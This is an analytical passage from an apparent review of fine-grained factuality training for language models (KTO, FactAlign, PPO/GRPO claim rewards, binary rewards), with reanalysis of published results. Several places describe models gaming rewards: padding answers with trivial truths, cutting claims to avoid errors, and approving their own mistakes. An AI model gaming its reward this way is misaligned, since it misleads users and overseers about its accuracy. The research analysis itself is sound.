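Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO without pairs by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to a reference answer 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. In another experiment, they discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the remaining ones more weight, and KTO still did better than DPO.

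Sentence-labelled data normally contains unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting examples so that the total weight of the good ones is 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. If four in five sentences are good, each bad sentence should therefore have 2.7 to 4 times the weight of a good one.

### Two losses in FactAlign

FactAlign, the method of Huang and Chen, applies KTO to the answer and to its sentences at the same time:

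$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+2.0\times\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(s_i\mid x,s_{<i}).$$

The first term is the ordinary KTO loss, which treats an answer as good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. Huang and Chen call the second term fKTO. In this term, $\ell$ is the KTO loss on one sentence given everything before it, and $N$ is the number of sentences. A sentence counts as good only if the evaluator marks all its claims as supported. Huang and Chen use $\beta=0.1$ for answers and 0.5 for sentences, reasoning that sentences have smaller log-ratios.

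These settings determine which label has more influence when an answer and one of its sentences have different labels. If all classes have a weight of one, the answer loss initially puts a factor of 0.1/4 = 0.025 on every token, and the sentence loss puts a factor of 2.0 × 0.5/4 = 0.25, divided by $N$, on each sentence.

| Sentence | Total push, 10 sentences | Total push, 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|
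| True, in a good answer | +0.050 | +0.033 |
| False, in a good answer | 0 | +0.017 |
| True, in a bad answer | 0 | −0.017 |
| False, in a bad answer | −0.050 | −0.033 |

In a ten-sentence answer, the two losses cancel exactly for the sentences that Mask-DPO would leave out. In longer answers, the answer's label outweighs the sentence's label, so training still makes false sentences in good answers more likely, though less strongly than true ones. Huang and Chen train on long answers, so this probably happens often. Summing the sentence losses instead of averaging them could prevent it.

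A reference point $z_0$ estimated from whole answers can be too high for single sentences, because an answer's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios. If answers have an average log-ratio of 10 and a sentence has one of 0.5, using the answers' $z_0$ would reduce the weight on that sentence's gradient to about 3% of its maximum. Huang and Chen define $z_0$ only for answers and do not explain how they estimate it for sentences.

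For each round, GPT-4-Turbo writes 30 new prompts on each of 38 topics. The model being trained answers them, and the evaluator labels the claims. Huang and Chen mix these answers with UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset whose pairs they split into separate good and bad answers. They train for one pass over the data, then sample again from the updated model, and do three rounds in total. Several passes over the same answers gave worse results, which they attribute to the answers no longer resembling what the model writes.

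### Most of the gain is recall

Huang and Chen tested the method on LongFact, a benchmark of questions about specific people, places, events and other objects, with an instruction to give as many details as possible. The claim counts below are approximations calculated from the published averages.

| Model | F1@100 | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, before | 61.74 | 77.41% | 52 | 15 |
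| Gemma-2B, after | 86.51 | 79.59% | 108 | 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini, before | 66.91 | 74.41% | 61 | 21 |
| Phi-3 Mini, after | 82.31 | 78.29% | 84 | 23 |
| Llama-3-8B, before | 79.98 | 71.89% | 87 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B, after | 87.32 | 78.46% | 104 | 29 |

Gemma's F1@100 rose by 25 points, mainly because its answers doubled in length, from 66.8 claims to 135.1. Precision rose by only two points, so the number of unsupported claims per answer nearly doubled too. Huang and Chen acknowledge that the method mostly increases the amount of information. The result was better for Llama-3, which already wrote long answers. After training, it made more supported claims and fewer unsupported ones.

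To separate the two effects for Gemma, note that with $S$ supported claims out of $C$, and no more than 100 supported,

$$F_1@100=\frac{2S}{C+100}.$$

This gives 62.0 for the original model. Raising precision to its new level without adding claims would bring the score to 63.8, while doubling the claims at the old precision would bring it to 87.3. (The recall formula that Huang and Chen print, which counts all claims, would give the original model 71.7 instead of the reported 61.74, so they must in fact have counted only supported ones.)

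The rule for labelling answers encourages this growth. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and counts as bad, while one with 90 supported and 40 unsupported claims scores 0.78 and counts as good. A trainer who cares more about avoiding errors than about coverage can label answers by precision instead. Huang and Chen varied the mix of precision-based and recall-based labels, and the balance between precision and recall in the trained models shifted accordingly.

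### What the sentence loss contributed

The overall results don't isolate the effect of the sentence loss, but Huang and Chen also trained Gemma for a single round with and without it. The table's last column estimates the number of claims from the other two columns by solving the formula above for $C$. The same calculation comes within 4% of the published number for models with fewer than 100 supported claims per answer, and the models in the table appear to stay under that limit. For the fully trained Gemma model, which exceeds it, the calculation gives 119 claims instead of 135.

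| Training data and losses, one round | F1@100 | Precision | Claims, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.74 | 77.41% | 66 |
| General data only | 68.86 | 69.93% | 97 |
| General data and answer labels | 73.12 | 73.27% | 100 |
| General data, answer labels and sentence labels | 77.10 | 78.44% | 97 |
| Answer and sentence labels, no general data | 61.33 | 65.72% | 87 |

Adding the sentence loss raised F1@100 by 4 points and precision by 5. The answers stayed about the same length by this estimate, so this part of the gain appears to come from accuracy rather than recall. General preference training had made the answers longer and less accurate. Labels on whole answers recovered less than half of the lost precision, and sentence labels recovered the rest. The two later rounds added mostly length, since precision rose by only one more point.

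This is the most direct evidence for single-sentence labels, but it comes from one pair of runs. Changing the answer threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 lowered F1@100 by 3.4 points, almost as much as removing the sentence loss. Removing the sentence loss also reduces the factuality data's influence relative to the general data. A better control would keep that loss but give every sentence the label of its answer. The same evaluator labelled the training data and scored the results.

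Huang and Chen report that the sentence loss occasionally made training unstable. They suspect that factuality examples were too sparse among the general ones, which made the estimate of the loss noisy. But training without the general data worked worse, because the model overfitted and often repeated itself. This fits the 2026 reproduction by Amatya and colleagues, in which the released model did better than its starting point but a model retrained without general data did not.

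Some of the benefit carries over to new topics. In a separate run with factuality data from only half of the topics, F1@100 was 7 points higher on those topics than with general data alone, and 4 points higher on the other half.

### When a label is wrong

With correct labels, a loss on single sentences can make a false sentence in a good answer less likely and a true sentence in a bad answer more likely, whereas Mask-DPO trains on neither. Wrong labels do more harm under this loss than under a mask.

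| Sentence | Evaluator's mistake | Mask-DPO | Single-sentence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in a good answer | labels it false | no push | down |
| False, in a good answer | labels it true | up | up |
| True, in a bad answer | labels it false | down | down |
| False, in a bad answer | labels it true | no push | up |

Suppose the evaluator wrongly rejects the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" in an otherwise excellent biography. Mask-DPO would lose one useful example, but a single-sentence loss would make the true statement less likely. FactAlign's answer loss would cancel this penalty in a ten-sentence answer and outweigh it in a longer one. However, this offset depends only on the answer being good, so it applies equally to any false sentences in the answer.

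If one rejected claim is enough to make a sentence count as bad, the evaluator's mistakes affect more sentences than claims, proportionally. At the error rates Amatya and colleagues found for a different evaluator, Huang and Chen's evaluator would reject about a third of the supported claims in biographies. If these errors were independent, a sentence with three true claims would count as bad about 70% of the time. Their evaluator may also reject true claims because it searches only Wikipedia.

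Giving extra weight to sentences labelled bad makes this worse. Suppose a true sentence appears in many answers and the evaluator labels it correctly 70% of the time. With equal weights, training makes the sentence more likely, which agrees with a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that KTO favours the majority when labels on two replies conflict. But if sentences labelled bad have more than 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times the weight of those labelled good, training makes the true sentence less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights above that limit for a dataset with four good sentences to each bad one.

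KTO's fading push gives little protection here. At $\beta=0.5$, the push on a mislabelled true sentence falls to half its maximum only when the log-ratio is 3.5 above the average drift, meaning the sentence has become about 34 times as likely relative to that average. Most sentences probably never move that far.

The evaluator can also err by accepting false claims. Huang and Chen print an answer from their trained Gemma model that lists a "Hague Convention on the Protection of the Rights of Visigothic Migrants (1998)". No such treaty exists, since the Visigoths were a people of late antiquity. The answer's F1@100 is 78.9, about the maximum for its 65 claims, so the evaluator must have accepted nearly every claim it extracted. If it accepted the invented treaty too, using this answer in another round of training would reward the error at both levels.

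Training on single sentences makes it easier to leave doubtful ones out of the loss, as Gunjal and colleagues do with segments marked unsure. In paired training, removing one sentence leaves another without a partner.

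## Rewarding each sentence or claim during reinforcement learning

Single-sentence losses use each label to raise or lower the probability of text that the model has already written. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, and a reward function scores them. Training makes text more likely if its reward is higher than expected and less likely if its reward is lower. An evaluator can still label every sentence or claim, but the trainer has to decide which tokens each label affects.

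### Where the reward counts

The factor on a token's gradient is now its advantage, the reward credited to the token minus the reward expected at that point. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, estimates the expected reward by sampling several answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, every token in it gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

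with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group. If $R_i$ is a sum or average of claim scores, the separate verdicts affect only the total. False sentences in a good answer therefore gain probability, as they do in response-level DPO.

PPO can use rewards placed at the end of each sentence. It trains a second model to predict future rewards, and credits each token with the rewards at or after it, usually giving distant rewards less weight. A more local rule credits each sentence only with its own reward.

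If each true sentence in the first biography of Marie Curie gets a reward of +1 and each false one gets −1, and the model normally gets 60% of its sentences right, the expected reward is 0.2 per sentence. The table leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and any discount on later rewards.

| Sentence | Total for the answer | Own and later rewards | Own reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
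| Born in Warsaw (true) | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Physics prize, 1903 (true) | +1.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Professorship at Oxford (false) | +1.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Died in 1934 (true) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

In this example, only the answer total rewards the Oxford error. Averaged over many samples, however, it pushes the model in the same direction as crediting each sentence with its own reward and the rewards of later sentences. The rewards of earlier sentences do not depend on the words that follow, so their effect on a later sentence averages out to zero. They still add noise, so training needs more samples to find the right direction.

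Crediting a sentence only with its own reward changes the average direction of the update, because it ignores the sentence's effect on the rest of the answer. If writing that Curie was born in Vienna leads the model to add that she grew up speaking German, this rule does not penalize the first claim for the second error. However, local credit is less noisy.

### Three reward models for one answer

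Wu and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2023 as Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). From the errors their annotators had marked, they trained three reward models. One scores each part of a sentence for relevance, repetition and coherence, one scores each sentence for factual accuracy, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. PPO then trains the language model on the combined reward

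$$r_t=\sum_{k}\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}(t=T^k_j)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $R_k$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $w_k$ is the weight of that model, and $T^k_j$ is the position of the segment's last token. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is one at that position and zero elsewhere. The last term penalizes the model being trained, at every token, for drifting from the starting model.

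In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence of its answer wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil, and the second correctly explains that the boiling point is lower. Each sentence earns 0.3 for relevance. The first gets −0.5 for accuracy and the second +0.5, and the whole answer gets 0.3 for completeness. With equal weights the total is +0.9, so a single reward for the whole answer could hide the false sentence.

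Wu and colleagues started from a T5-large model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 example answers. For comparison, they trained the same model on preference rankings from the same workers. Automatic tests and human raters both found fewer errors of every type, including factual errors, with the fine-grained rewards. Changing the weight given to each of the three rewards changed what kind of answers the model wrote, and the rewards conflicted with each other. For example, a completeness reward encourages the model to add information, and each addition is another chance to make a factual error.

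That comparison changes the kind of feedback as well as the placement of the reward. A second experiment, on toxic language, comes closer to isolating placement. An automatic detector rates a text's toxicity $\tau$ from 0 to 1. The whole-text reward is $1-\tau(y)$, while sentence $j$ earns the change it causes:

$$r_j=\tau(s_1,\dots,s_{j-1})-\tau(s_1,\dots,s_j).$$

The intermediate values cancel when the sentence rewards are added up, so both versions give the same total, apart from a constant. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with each version and recorded the highest toxicity among four samples per prompt. The average of this score fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one reward at the end, and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also reduced fluency less. Perplexity rose from 9.58 before training to 9.77 with sentence rewards and 11.75 with the single reward.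 These results are averages over three runs, with texts of at most 48 tokens. Changing only where rewards are given can therefore make training much more efficient, even for short texts, though a longer run with the single reward might have narrowed the gap.

### From claim verdicts to tokens

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to single claims and replaced the human labels with automatic ones. The model being trained itself checks the claims in each sentence against retrieved passages and sorts them into five classes: correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, and wrong. It also rates each claim's importance from 1 to 5.

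Each correct claim receives a positive reward, and each false or unverifiable claim a negative one, both scaled by the claim's importance. Each sentence also receives a reward for informativeness, which grows with the logarithm of its claims' combined importance. Additional claims therefore add less and less reward, and a sentence with almost no information receives a negative reward. As before, penalizing unverifiable claims could discourage the model from stating true but poorly documented facts.

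The system finds the longest common subsequence of a claim and its sentence, which is the longest series of matching tokens in the same order, with gaps allowed, and places the claim's reward on the last match. In "She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912", the false claim that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1912 matches "won", "Nobel", "in" and "1912", so its negative reward goes on "1912". The reward for the true claim goes on "1903". If the sentence had been "In 1912, she won a Nobel Prize", the last match would have been "Prize", but the penalty would still have reached "1912" because PPO also credits the tokens before a reward.

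Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and used a larger model to score the results. They also tested the same feedback as sentence rewards and as one reward for the whole answer. These are the results for biographies, which were not part of the training data:

| Reward placed on | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / incorrect claims | Score | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / incorrect claims | Score |
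|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.9 / 23.1 | 46.7% | 17.6 / 12.5 | 48.7% |
| Whole answer | 20.2 / 20.0 | 49.3% | 15.9 / 9.3 | 51.6% |
| Sentence | 19.7 / 18.4 | 50.6% | 17.1 / 10.8 | 52.0% |
| Claim | 17.5 / 15.5 | 52.3% | 17.3 / 11.0 | 55.8% |

The score rose with each finer placement, but the two models improved in different ways. Qwen made fewer claims and declined to answer more often, responding to 59% of the biography prompts instead of 73%. Llama wrote more correct claims and more incorrect ones with claim rewards than with a single reward. When precision is calculated over all its claims together instead of averaged across biographies, the single reward does slightly better (63% against 61%). On the HotpotQA questions, claim rewards gave Llama clearly better results by either measure. The evidence favours finer placement, as *FARCA*'s did, but the gains are a few points at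 most and Wen and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

A model that judges itself is more likely to learn to approve its own mistakes, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, though the retrieved passages limit this risk. With a separate, fixed Qwen judge, Llama's biographies scored slightly higher (57.1%), but the number of correct claims fell from 17.3 to 6.8.

A detector that reads the model's internal activations, like the one Obeso and colleagues trained, could in principle score tokens without any search. But training might change the activations so that the detector misses errors, without making the errors less common.

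### Image descriptions and the temptation to say less

Long and colleagues argue that whole-answer rewards encourage a model to avoid errors by making fewer claims. Their method, SCAPO, rewards each part of a sentence in an image description according to the objects it mentions:

- any object that is not in the image: −1
- at least one new object that is in the image, and no false ones: +1
- only objects that the description has already mentioned correctly: 0
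- no objects that the system can check: −0.1

Every token in the segment gets this number as its advantage. SCAPO works much like a single-sentence loss applied to fresh samples, because it does not compare answers within a group or subtract an expected reward.

The labels come from a table covering 5,000 photographs and 160 kinds of object. An image model labeled each object as present or absent in each photograph. For every kind of object, Long and colleagues checked 30 random images and revised the instructions until a new sample contained no errors. An error-free sample of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of almost 10%. Training then looks up labels in the table instead of running an evaluator.

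They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SCAPO, GRPO, and two GRPO variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, using the same object labels each time. The table shows the harmonic mean of coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of objects in the image that the description mentions, and accuracy is the share of mentioned objects that are really in the image.

| Training | AMBER | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 |
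| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 |

All three whole-answer methods did worse than no training. In a separate test with detailed descriptions, GRPO cut the average number of facts from 41.6 to 31.7 and DAPO cut it to 24.3, while SCAPO kept it about the same. SCAPO's gain on AMBER came almost entirely from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 4.9% to 4.8%.

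It is unclear how much of this is due to finer credit, since a reward that counts only errors can by itself teach a model to say less. When Long and colleagues used the hallucination rate as a whole-answer reward, hallucinations fell to 4% but coverage collapsed. When they rewarded the combined score instead, coverage rose but hallucinations increased to 17%. Changing the reward was enough to stop the model from saying less, but not to make it both thorough and accurate. The model trained with SCAPO was both, but SCAPO also drops the comparison within groups.

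Even finer credit, with rewards on single objects, did not help. It made training unstable, and hallucinations rose along with coverage. Long and colleagues suggest that rewarding objects separately breaks up the meaning of the text.

The number of labels mattered at least as much as their placement. With the standard MS COCO labels, which cover about half as many of the objects the model mentions, the same algorithm raised AMBER coverage to just 66.1%. The denser labels account for about three-quarters of the coverage gain. For text, the equivalent would be an evaluator that can determine whether more of the claims in an answer are true.

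### Better credit or less noise?

Finer rewards might help because they credit each segment correctly, or only because they make the training signal less noisy. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in models they trained to write multi-section research reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each section on its coherence, its relevance to the question and how well it followed its title. None of these scores measures factual accuracy, so the study is evidence about credit assignment in long texts in general.

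In their method, SH-PRM, the model writes eight versions of one section after the same opening, and GRPO compares only those versions. Ordinary GRPO compares complete reports. A control called Vanilla PRM scores the sections separately but adds the scores into one reward, and uses a larger group of samples to reduce noise. The results for Qwen3-8B on two writing benchmarks were:

| Training | DeepResearch Bench | WritingBench |
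|---|---|---|
| One score for the report | 33.42 | 63.7 |
| Section scores, added up | 34.16 | 68.8 |
| Each section trained on its own score | 35.61 | 70.6 |

Scoring the sections separately accounts for a third of the total gain on DeepResearch Bench and three-quarters of the gain on WritingBench. The rest comes with local training. Xu and colleagues conclude that lower noise cannot explain the difference, because Vanilla PRM still performed worse despite its larger groups.

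The control is too weak to support that conclusion. Xu and colleagues show that if a report has $T$ sections with unrelated scores, the total has $T$ times the variance of one section's score, or up to $T^2$ times if the scores rise and fall together. With four sections, Vanilla PRM would need between 4 and 16 times as many samples to remove the extra noise. They describe increasing the group size to match the number of sections, but reports average about four sections and the stated group size is eight throughout. It is therefore unclear how much the control reduced the noise.

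The paper's theory does not separate the explanations either. It treats the rewards of all other sections as interference. The rewards of earlier sections are pure noise, but those of later sections may reflect real effects of the current one. SH-PRM also trains on each section after a reference version of the preceding text, whereas the other methods train on complete reports written by the model. Some of SH-PRM's advantage may come from the better preceding text, as it did with sentence pairs for image descriptions.

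A version of SH-PRM with one overall score per section is simpler to compare with ordinary GRPO. On DeepResearch Bench, this version beat GRPO by 1.1 points with Qwen3-8B, 0.5 with Qwen3-32B and 2.0 with Llama-3-8B. Replacing the overall score with the three separate ones added another 1.1, 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model, better scoring improved results much more than local credit did.

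SH-PRM also trained faster than ordinary GRPO. Each step took longer, at 52.8 seconds instead of 45.2, but SH-PRM reached its target in 300 steps, or 4.4 hours, while GRPO was still unstable after 450 steps, or 5.6 hours. The score rose from 34.3 with two sections to 37.0 with six, then fell to 33.2 with eight.

Three annotators ranked the reports without knowing which model had written them, and preferred SH-PRM to ordinary GRPO in 56% of comparisons. The paper also reports mean ranks of 1.84, 2.41 and 2.72 for SH-PRM, GRPO and the untrained model. At least one of these is wrong, because the mean ranks for strict rankings of three reports must add up to 6. The published win rates imply mean ranks of 1.84, 2.00 and 2.16, a much smaller difference between the methods.

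### Whole-answer rewards that balance precision and recall

Some researchers report large gains without rewarding sentences or claims individually. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use claim labels to design a better reward for the whole answer. Before training, they sample eight answers per question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and put the supported ones on a checklist. They also train a small reward model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a new claim is true without searching.

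During training, half of the factuality reward is the average truth score of the answer's claims. A quarter is the share of all checklist facts that the answer covers correctly, and the last quarter is the share it gets right among only the checklist facts it mentions. GRPO applies the total, along with smaller rewards for quality, format and length, to every token.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. The last two columns come from LongFact, where a response with 64 supported claims gets full recall.

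| Training | FActScore | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 68.5% | 61.4% |
| GRPO, FActScore as the reward | 54.8% | 69.0% | 63.4% |
| GRPO, truth score only | 69.6% | 79.3% | 63.3% |
| GRPO, checklist only | 48.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| GRPO, full reward | 61.2% | 70.4% | 77.6% |

The full reward improved both precision and recall without sentence-level credit. In the ablations, the truth score mainly raised precision and the checklist mainly raised recall, so the reward needs both. On another benchmark, LongWiki, training on the truth score alone cut recall from 66% to 37%.

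In a second set of runs, which started from a fine-tuned model, a simpler reward of FActScore plus the number of claims gave an F1@64 of 68.5% on LongFact, close to the full method's 69.2%. Rewarding FActScore alone gave 50.4%, so much of the benefit in these runs came from rewarding the model for making more claims.

The reward also takes less time to compute than FActScore, about 2 seconds per answer compared with 10.6, after a one-time preparation of 20 hours. Li and colleagues list the lack of finer rewards as a limitation and suggest sentence-level rewards as future work. Their reward model already scores every claim, so a natural next experiment would be to assign each claim's score to that claim's tokens.

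### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) argues against partial credit. Its reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and retrieved web passages, and 0 if it finds any. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer at once without extracting claims, which makes it two to four times as fast as checking each claim.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this binary reward and, for comparison, with a continuous reward from VERISCORE, the claim-by-claim evaluator. On long answers, the share of incorrect claims fell from 76.2% before training to 45.8% with the binary reward, 51.7% with VERISCORE and 66.9% with DPO. (The paper elsewhere gives the untrained model's rate as 61.9%, probably an average over two benchmarks.) The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and by 22.8%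 with VERISCORE. Training with the binary reward barely changed the number of correct claims.

The main argument for a binary reward is that it gives the model less to exploit. Suppose an answer contains eight true claims and two false ones. Adding ten trivial truths, such as "Marie Curie was a scientist", raises its precision from 80% to 90% and raises a sum of +1 and −1 scores from 6 to 16. The binary reward stays at 0 until both errors are gone. Changing the style so that the evaluator extracts more claims also earns nothing. Chen and colleagues report that continuous rewards were vulnerable to stylistic biases and to errors in retrieval and checking.

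The theory of reward with a drift penalty supports this argument. The best possible model for a reward $R$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Because the reward has only two values and Chen and colleagues use a small $\beta$ of 0.001 for this model, the optimum is practically the starting model restricted to answers that pass the check. Those answers keep their original relative probabilities, so there is no incentive to favor one style over another among them. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the incentives are the same.

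A binary reward also avoids one of the two credit errors of response-level training. If the verifier is right, an answer with a reward of 1 contains no false sentences, so training never makes a false sentence more likely. Training still makes true sentences in failed answers less likely, but this effect can be fairly weak. When one answer in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and each failed answer only −0.38.

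The experiment does not prove that the binary form caused the improvement. VERISCORE rejects claims that lack support, while Chen and colleagues' verifier checks only for contradictions. Amatya and colleagues' audit found that about a third of the claims VERISCORE rejected were supported, so the binary reward may have worked better partly because it penalized fewer true statements. The two rewards also use different amounts of retrieved text. Chen and colleagues stop training if any general benchmark drops by more than 10%, yet the VERISCORE run's score fell by 22.8% on one of them, so the rule may not have constrained both runs equally. A fairer test would compare a binary and a continuous reward based on the same verdicts.

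In long answers, a binary reward can leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. GRPO needs at least one success and one failure in each group, because all advantages are zero if every answer earns the same reward. If errors are independent, the share of groups of eight that meet this condition is:

| Claims per answer | 80% of claims true | 95% of claims true |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 87% |
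| 10 | 60% | 98% |
| 20 | 9% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.01% | 47% |

If an answer is rewarded only when every claim passes, a model that is right 80% of the time will rarely earn a reward for a 20-claim answer. In most groups, every answer then fails and the model learns nothing. A verifier that misses errors would make successes more common, but some of the rewarded answers would contain false claims. Flagging true claims as false also does more harm in long answers. If the verifier wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a third of fully correct 20-claim answers earn nothing. If the reward were the average over claims, each wrong flag would lower it by only five percentage points.

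The reward does not measure the severity of errors, so a biography with one wrong date scores the same as a complete invention. It also favours short answers. Suppose half of the starting model's answers contain 5 claims and half contain 20, and each claim has a 90% chance of being true. The short answers pass 59% of the time and the long ones 12%, so 83% of passing answers are short. "I don't know" passes every time. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this shift, and Chen and colleagues found little loss of correct claims, but the incentive to shorten answers grows with their length. TruthRL, a method described by Li and colleagues, rewards correct answers, hallucinations and abstentions separately, so a trainer can value a correct answer more than an abstention.

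Applying the all-or-nothing rule to short segments avoids the shortage of successes. SCAPO does this by counting a whole segment as bad if it contains any false object. When Long and colleagues let true objects offset false ones instead, the trained model hallucinated just as often, in 33.3% of answers on the 96-question MMHal-Bench. Partial credit within a short segment therefore seems to do little harm. Giving the full reward for repeated objects raised the rate to 37.5%, although that is a difference of only four answers.

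## Checking that a reported gain is a gain in accuracy

Many reported gains from sentence-level or claim-level credit are only a few points on an automatic score. A different random seed, shorter answers or a new evaluator can change the score by as much. To attribute a gain to the finer labels, a trainer needs to compare the run with a response-level run that differs only in the loss, and to measure how the answers changed as well as the score.

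### Changing only the loss

Both runs should use the same sampled answers, labels and starting model, and train for the same number of steps. The response-level run uses the labels only to rank answers, while the other run also uses them in the loss. This requires a second training run but no extra labels. Gu and colleagues met these conditions when they trained Llama with and without their mask. Their comparison with FactTune did not meet them, because the two methods used different evaluators to choose pairs.

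Identical settings can still favour the new loss over DPO if researchers tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ only for the new loss. Giving each method the same number of tuning runs avoids this. Researchers could also train with the same number of sentences masked at random, to test whether the gain comes from the truth labels or from training on less text.

The final scores should come from an evaluator that did not make the training labels. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on ANAH-v2 for both labeling and scoring, and Huang and Chen used GPT-3.5 with the same copy of Wikipedia for both. In an October 2026 reproduction study, Amatya and colleagues scored the answers of several trained models with the reward used to train each one. FactAlign's answers scored significantly better than the untrained model's under its own reward, but not under VERISCORE, which was not used in its training.

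Training should also run several times with different seeds. Gu and colleagues average five replications but do not say whether they trained five models or tested one model five times. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* reports three runs each of DPO and a modified version, F-DPO, on a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The average hallucination rates were 41.3% and 29.2%, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.4 points. Single runs therefore had standard deviations of about 1.2 and 0.7 points, and the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. On that test, a lead of less than 3 points from a single pair of runs could easily be due to the seeds. Three runs of one small model give only a rough estimate, but many of the gains from finer credit are no larger than 3 points.

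Evaluators add noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same model twice on 64 prompts, the results differed by 1.5 points. They therefore scored both models in one session and compared their scores prompt by prompt, which removes the variation due to some prompts being harder than others. With 190 prompts, this gave a confidence interval of about ±1.4 points. Halving that interval would take roughly four times as many prompts.

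### Fewer claims or more accurate ones

A model can raise its precision by leaving claims out. Mask-DPO made biographies more precise, but they also contained fewer supported claims. Whether the biographies are better depends on how many true claims a reader wants. In F1@K, K represents that number.

The published averages allow an approximate calculation if they are treated as describing one typical answer. For the untrained model, recall at K = 20 is 16.83/20 = 0.8415, so

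$$F_1@20=\frac{2\times0.3029\times0.8415}{0.3029+0.8415}=0.445.$$

The same calculation for the other models gives:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims | F1@20 | F1@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 30.29% | 16.83 | 0.445 | 0.352 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.39% | 12.16 | 0.478 | 0.343 |
| FactTune | 37.97% | 15.93 | 0.514 | 0.389 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | 40.47% | 23.58 | 0.576 | 0.480 |

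Mask-DPO's F1 score is higher than the untrained model's at K = 20 and slightly lower at K = 40. The two are equal at a K of about 33, so the untrained model would be better for a reader who wants more true claims than that. Both of Mask-DPO's F1 scores are well below those of the 70-billion-parameter model.

FactTune, which trains on whole answers, beats the sentence-level method, Mask-DPO, at both values of K and at any K above about 13. FactTune has an advantage here, because FActScore was used both to select its training pairs and to score these biographies. Even so, the biography results do not show that Mask-DPO is better when coverage is included in the score.

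These figures are approximate because an evaluator normally calculates F1@K for each answer and then averages the results. The published precisions are also averages over answers. Pooling all the claims gives a precision of 34.8% for the untrained model and 44.4% for Mask-DPO, and their F1@K scores are then equal at about K = 27 instead. The order of the four models at K = 20 and K = 40 stays the same.

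After Mask-DPO training, the biographies contained 21 fewer claims on average. Unsupported claims made up 65% of the original claims but 78% of the net loss, so training did more than shorten the biographies at random. Stopping earlier could have a similar effect, however, because late sentences in a biography tend to be less accurate. An easy control would be to cut the untrained model's biographies to the length of the trained model's and score them again. If precision rose just as much, training would have taught the model little beyond stopping earlier.

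### The reproduction study

Amatya and colleagues reproduced five factuality methods, first in their original set-ups and then on a common benchmark. Of the five, only FactAlign has a sentence-level loss. FLAME applies DPO to whole answers. FactGRPO, the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, uses reinforcement learning and gives each answer one reward based on its claim counts. KnowRL and FAITH also use reinforcement learning, with rewards suited to short questions that have a known answer.

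FactAlign gave mixed results in its original set-up. The Llama-3-8B model that Huang and Chen released scored 2.68 points higher in F1@100 than its base on LongFact, with a confidence interval from 1.28 to 4.15. Both models made about 45 claims per answer, but the released model had more supported claims (32.4 against 30.5) and fewer unsupported ones (12.0 against 14.7), so longer answers cannot explain the gain. The gain was 3.13 points when the evidence came from Wikipedia instead of web search. However, the evaluator had the same general design as the one that labelled FactAlign's training data. The published gain of 7.3 points is not directly comparable because it was measured on a different version of LongFact.

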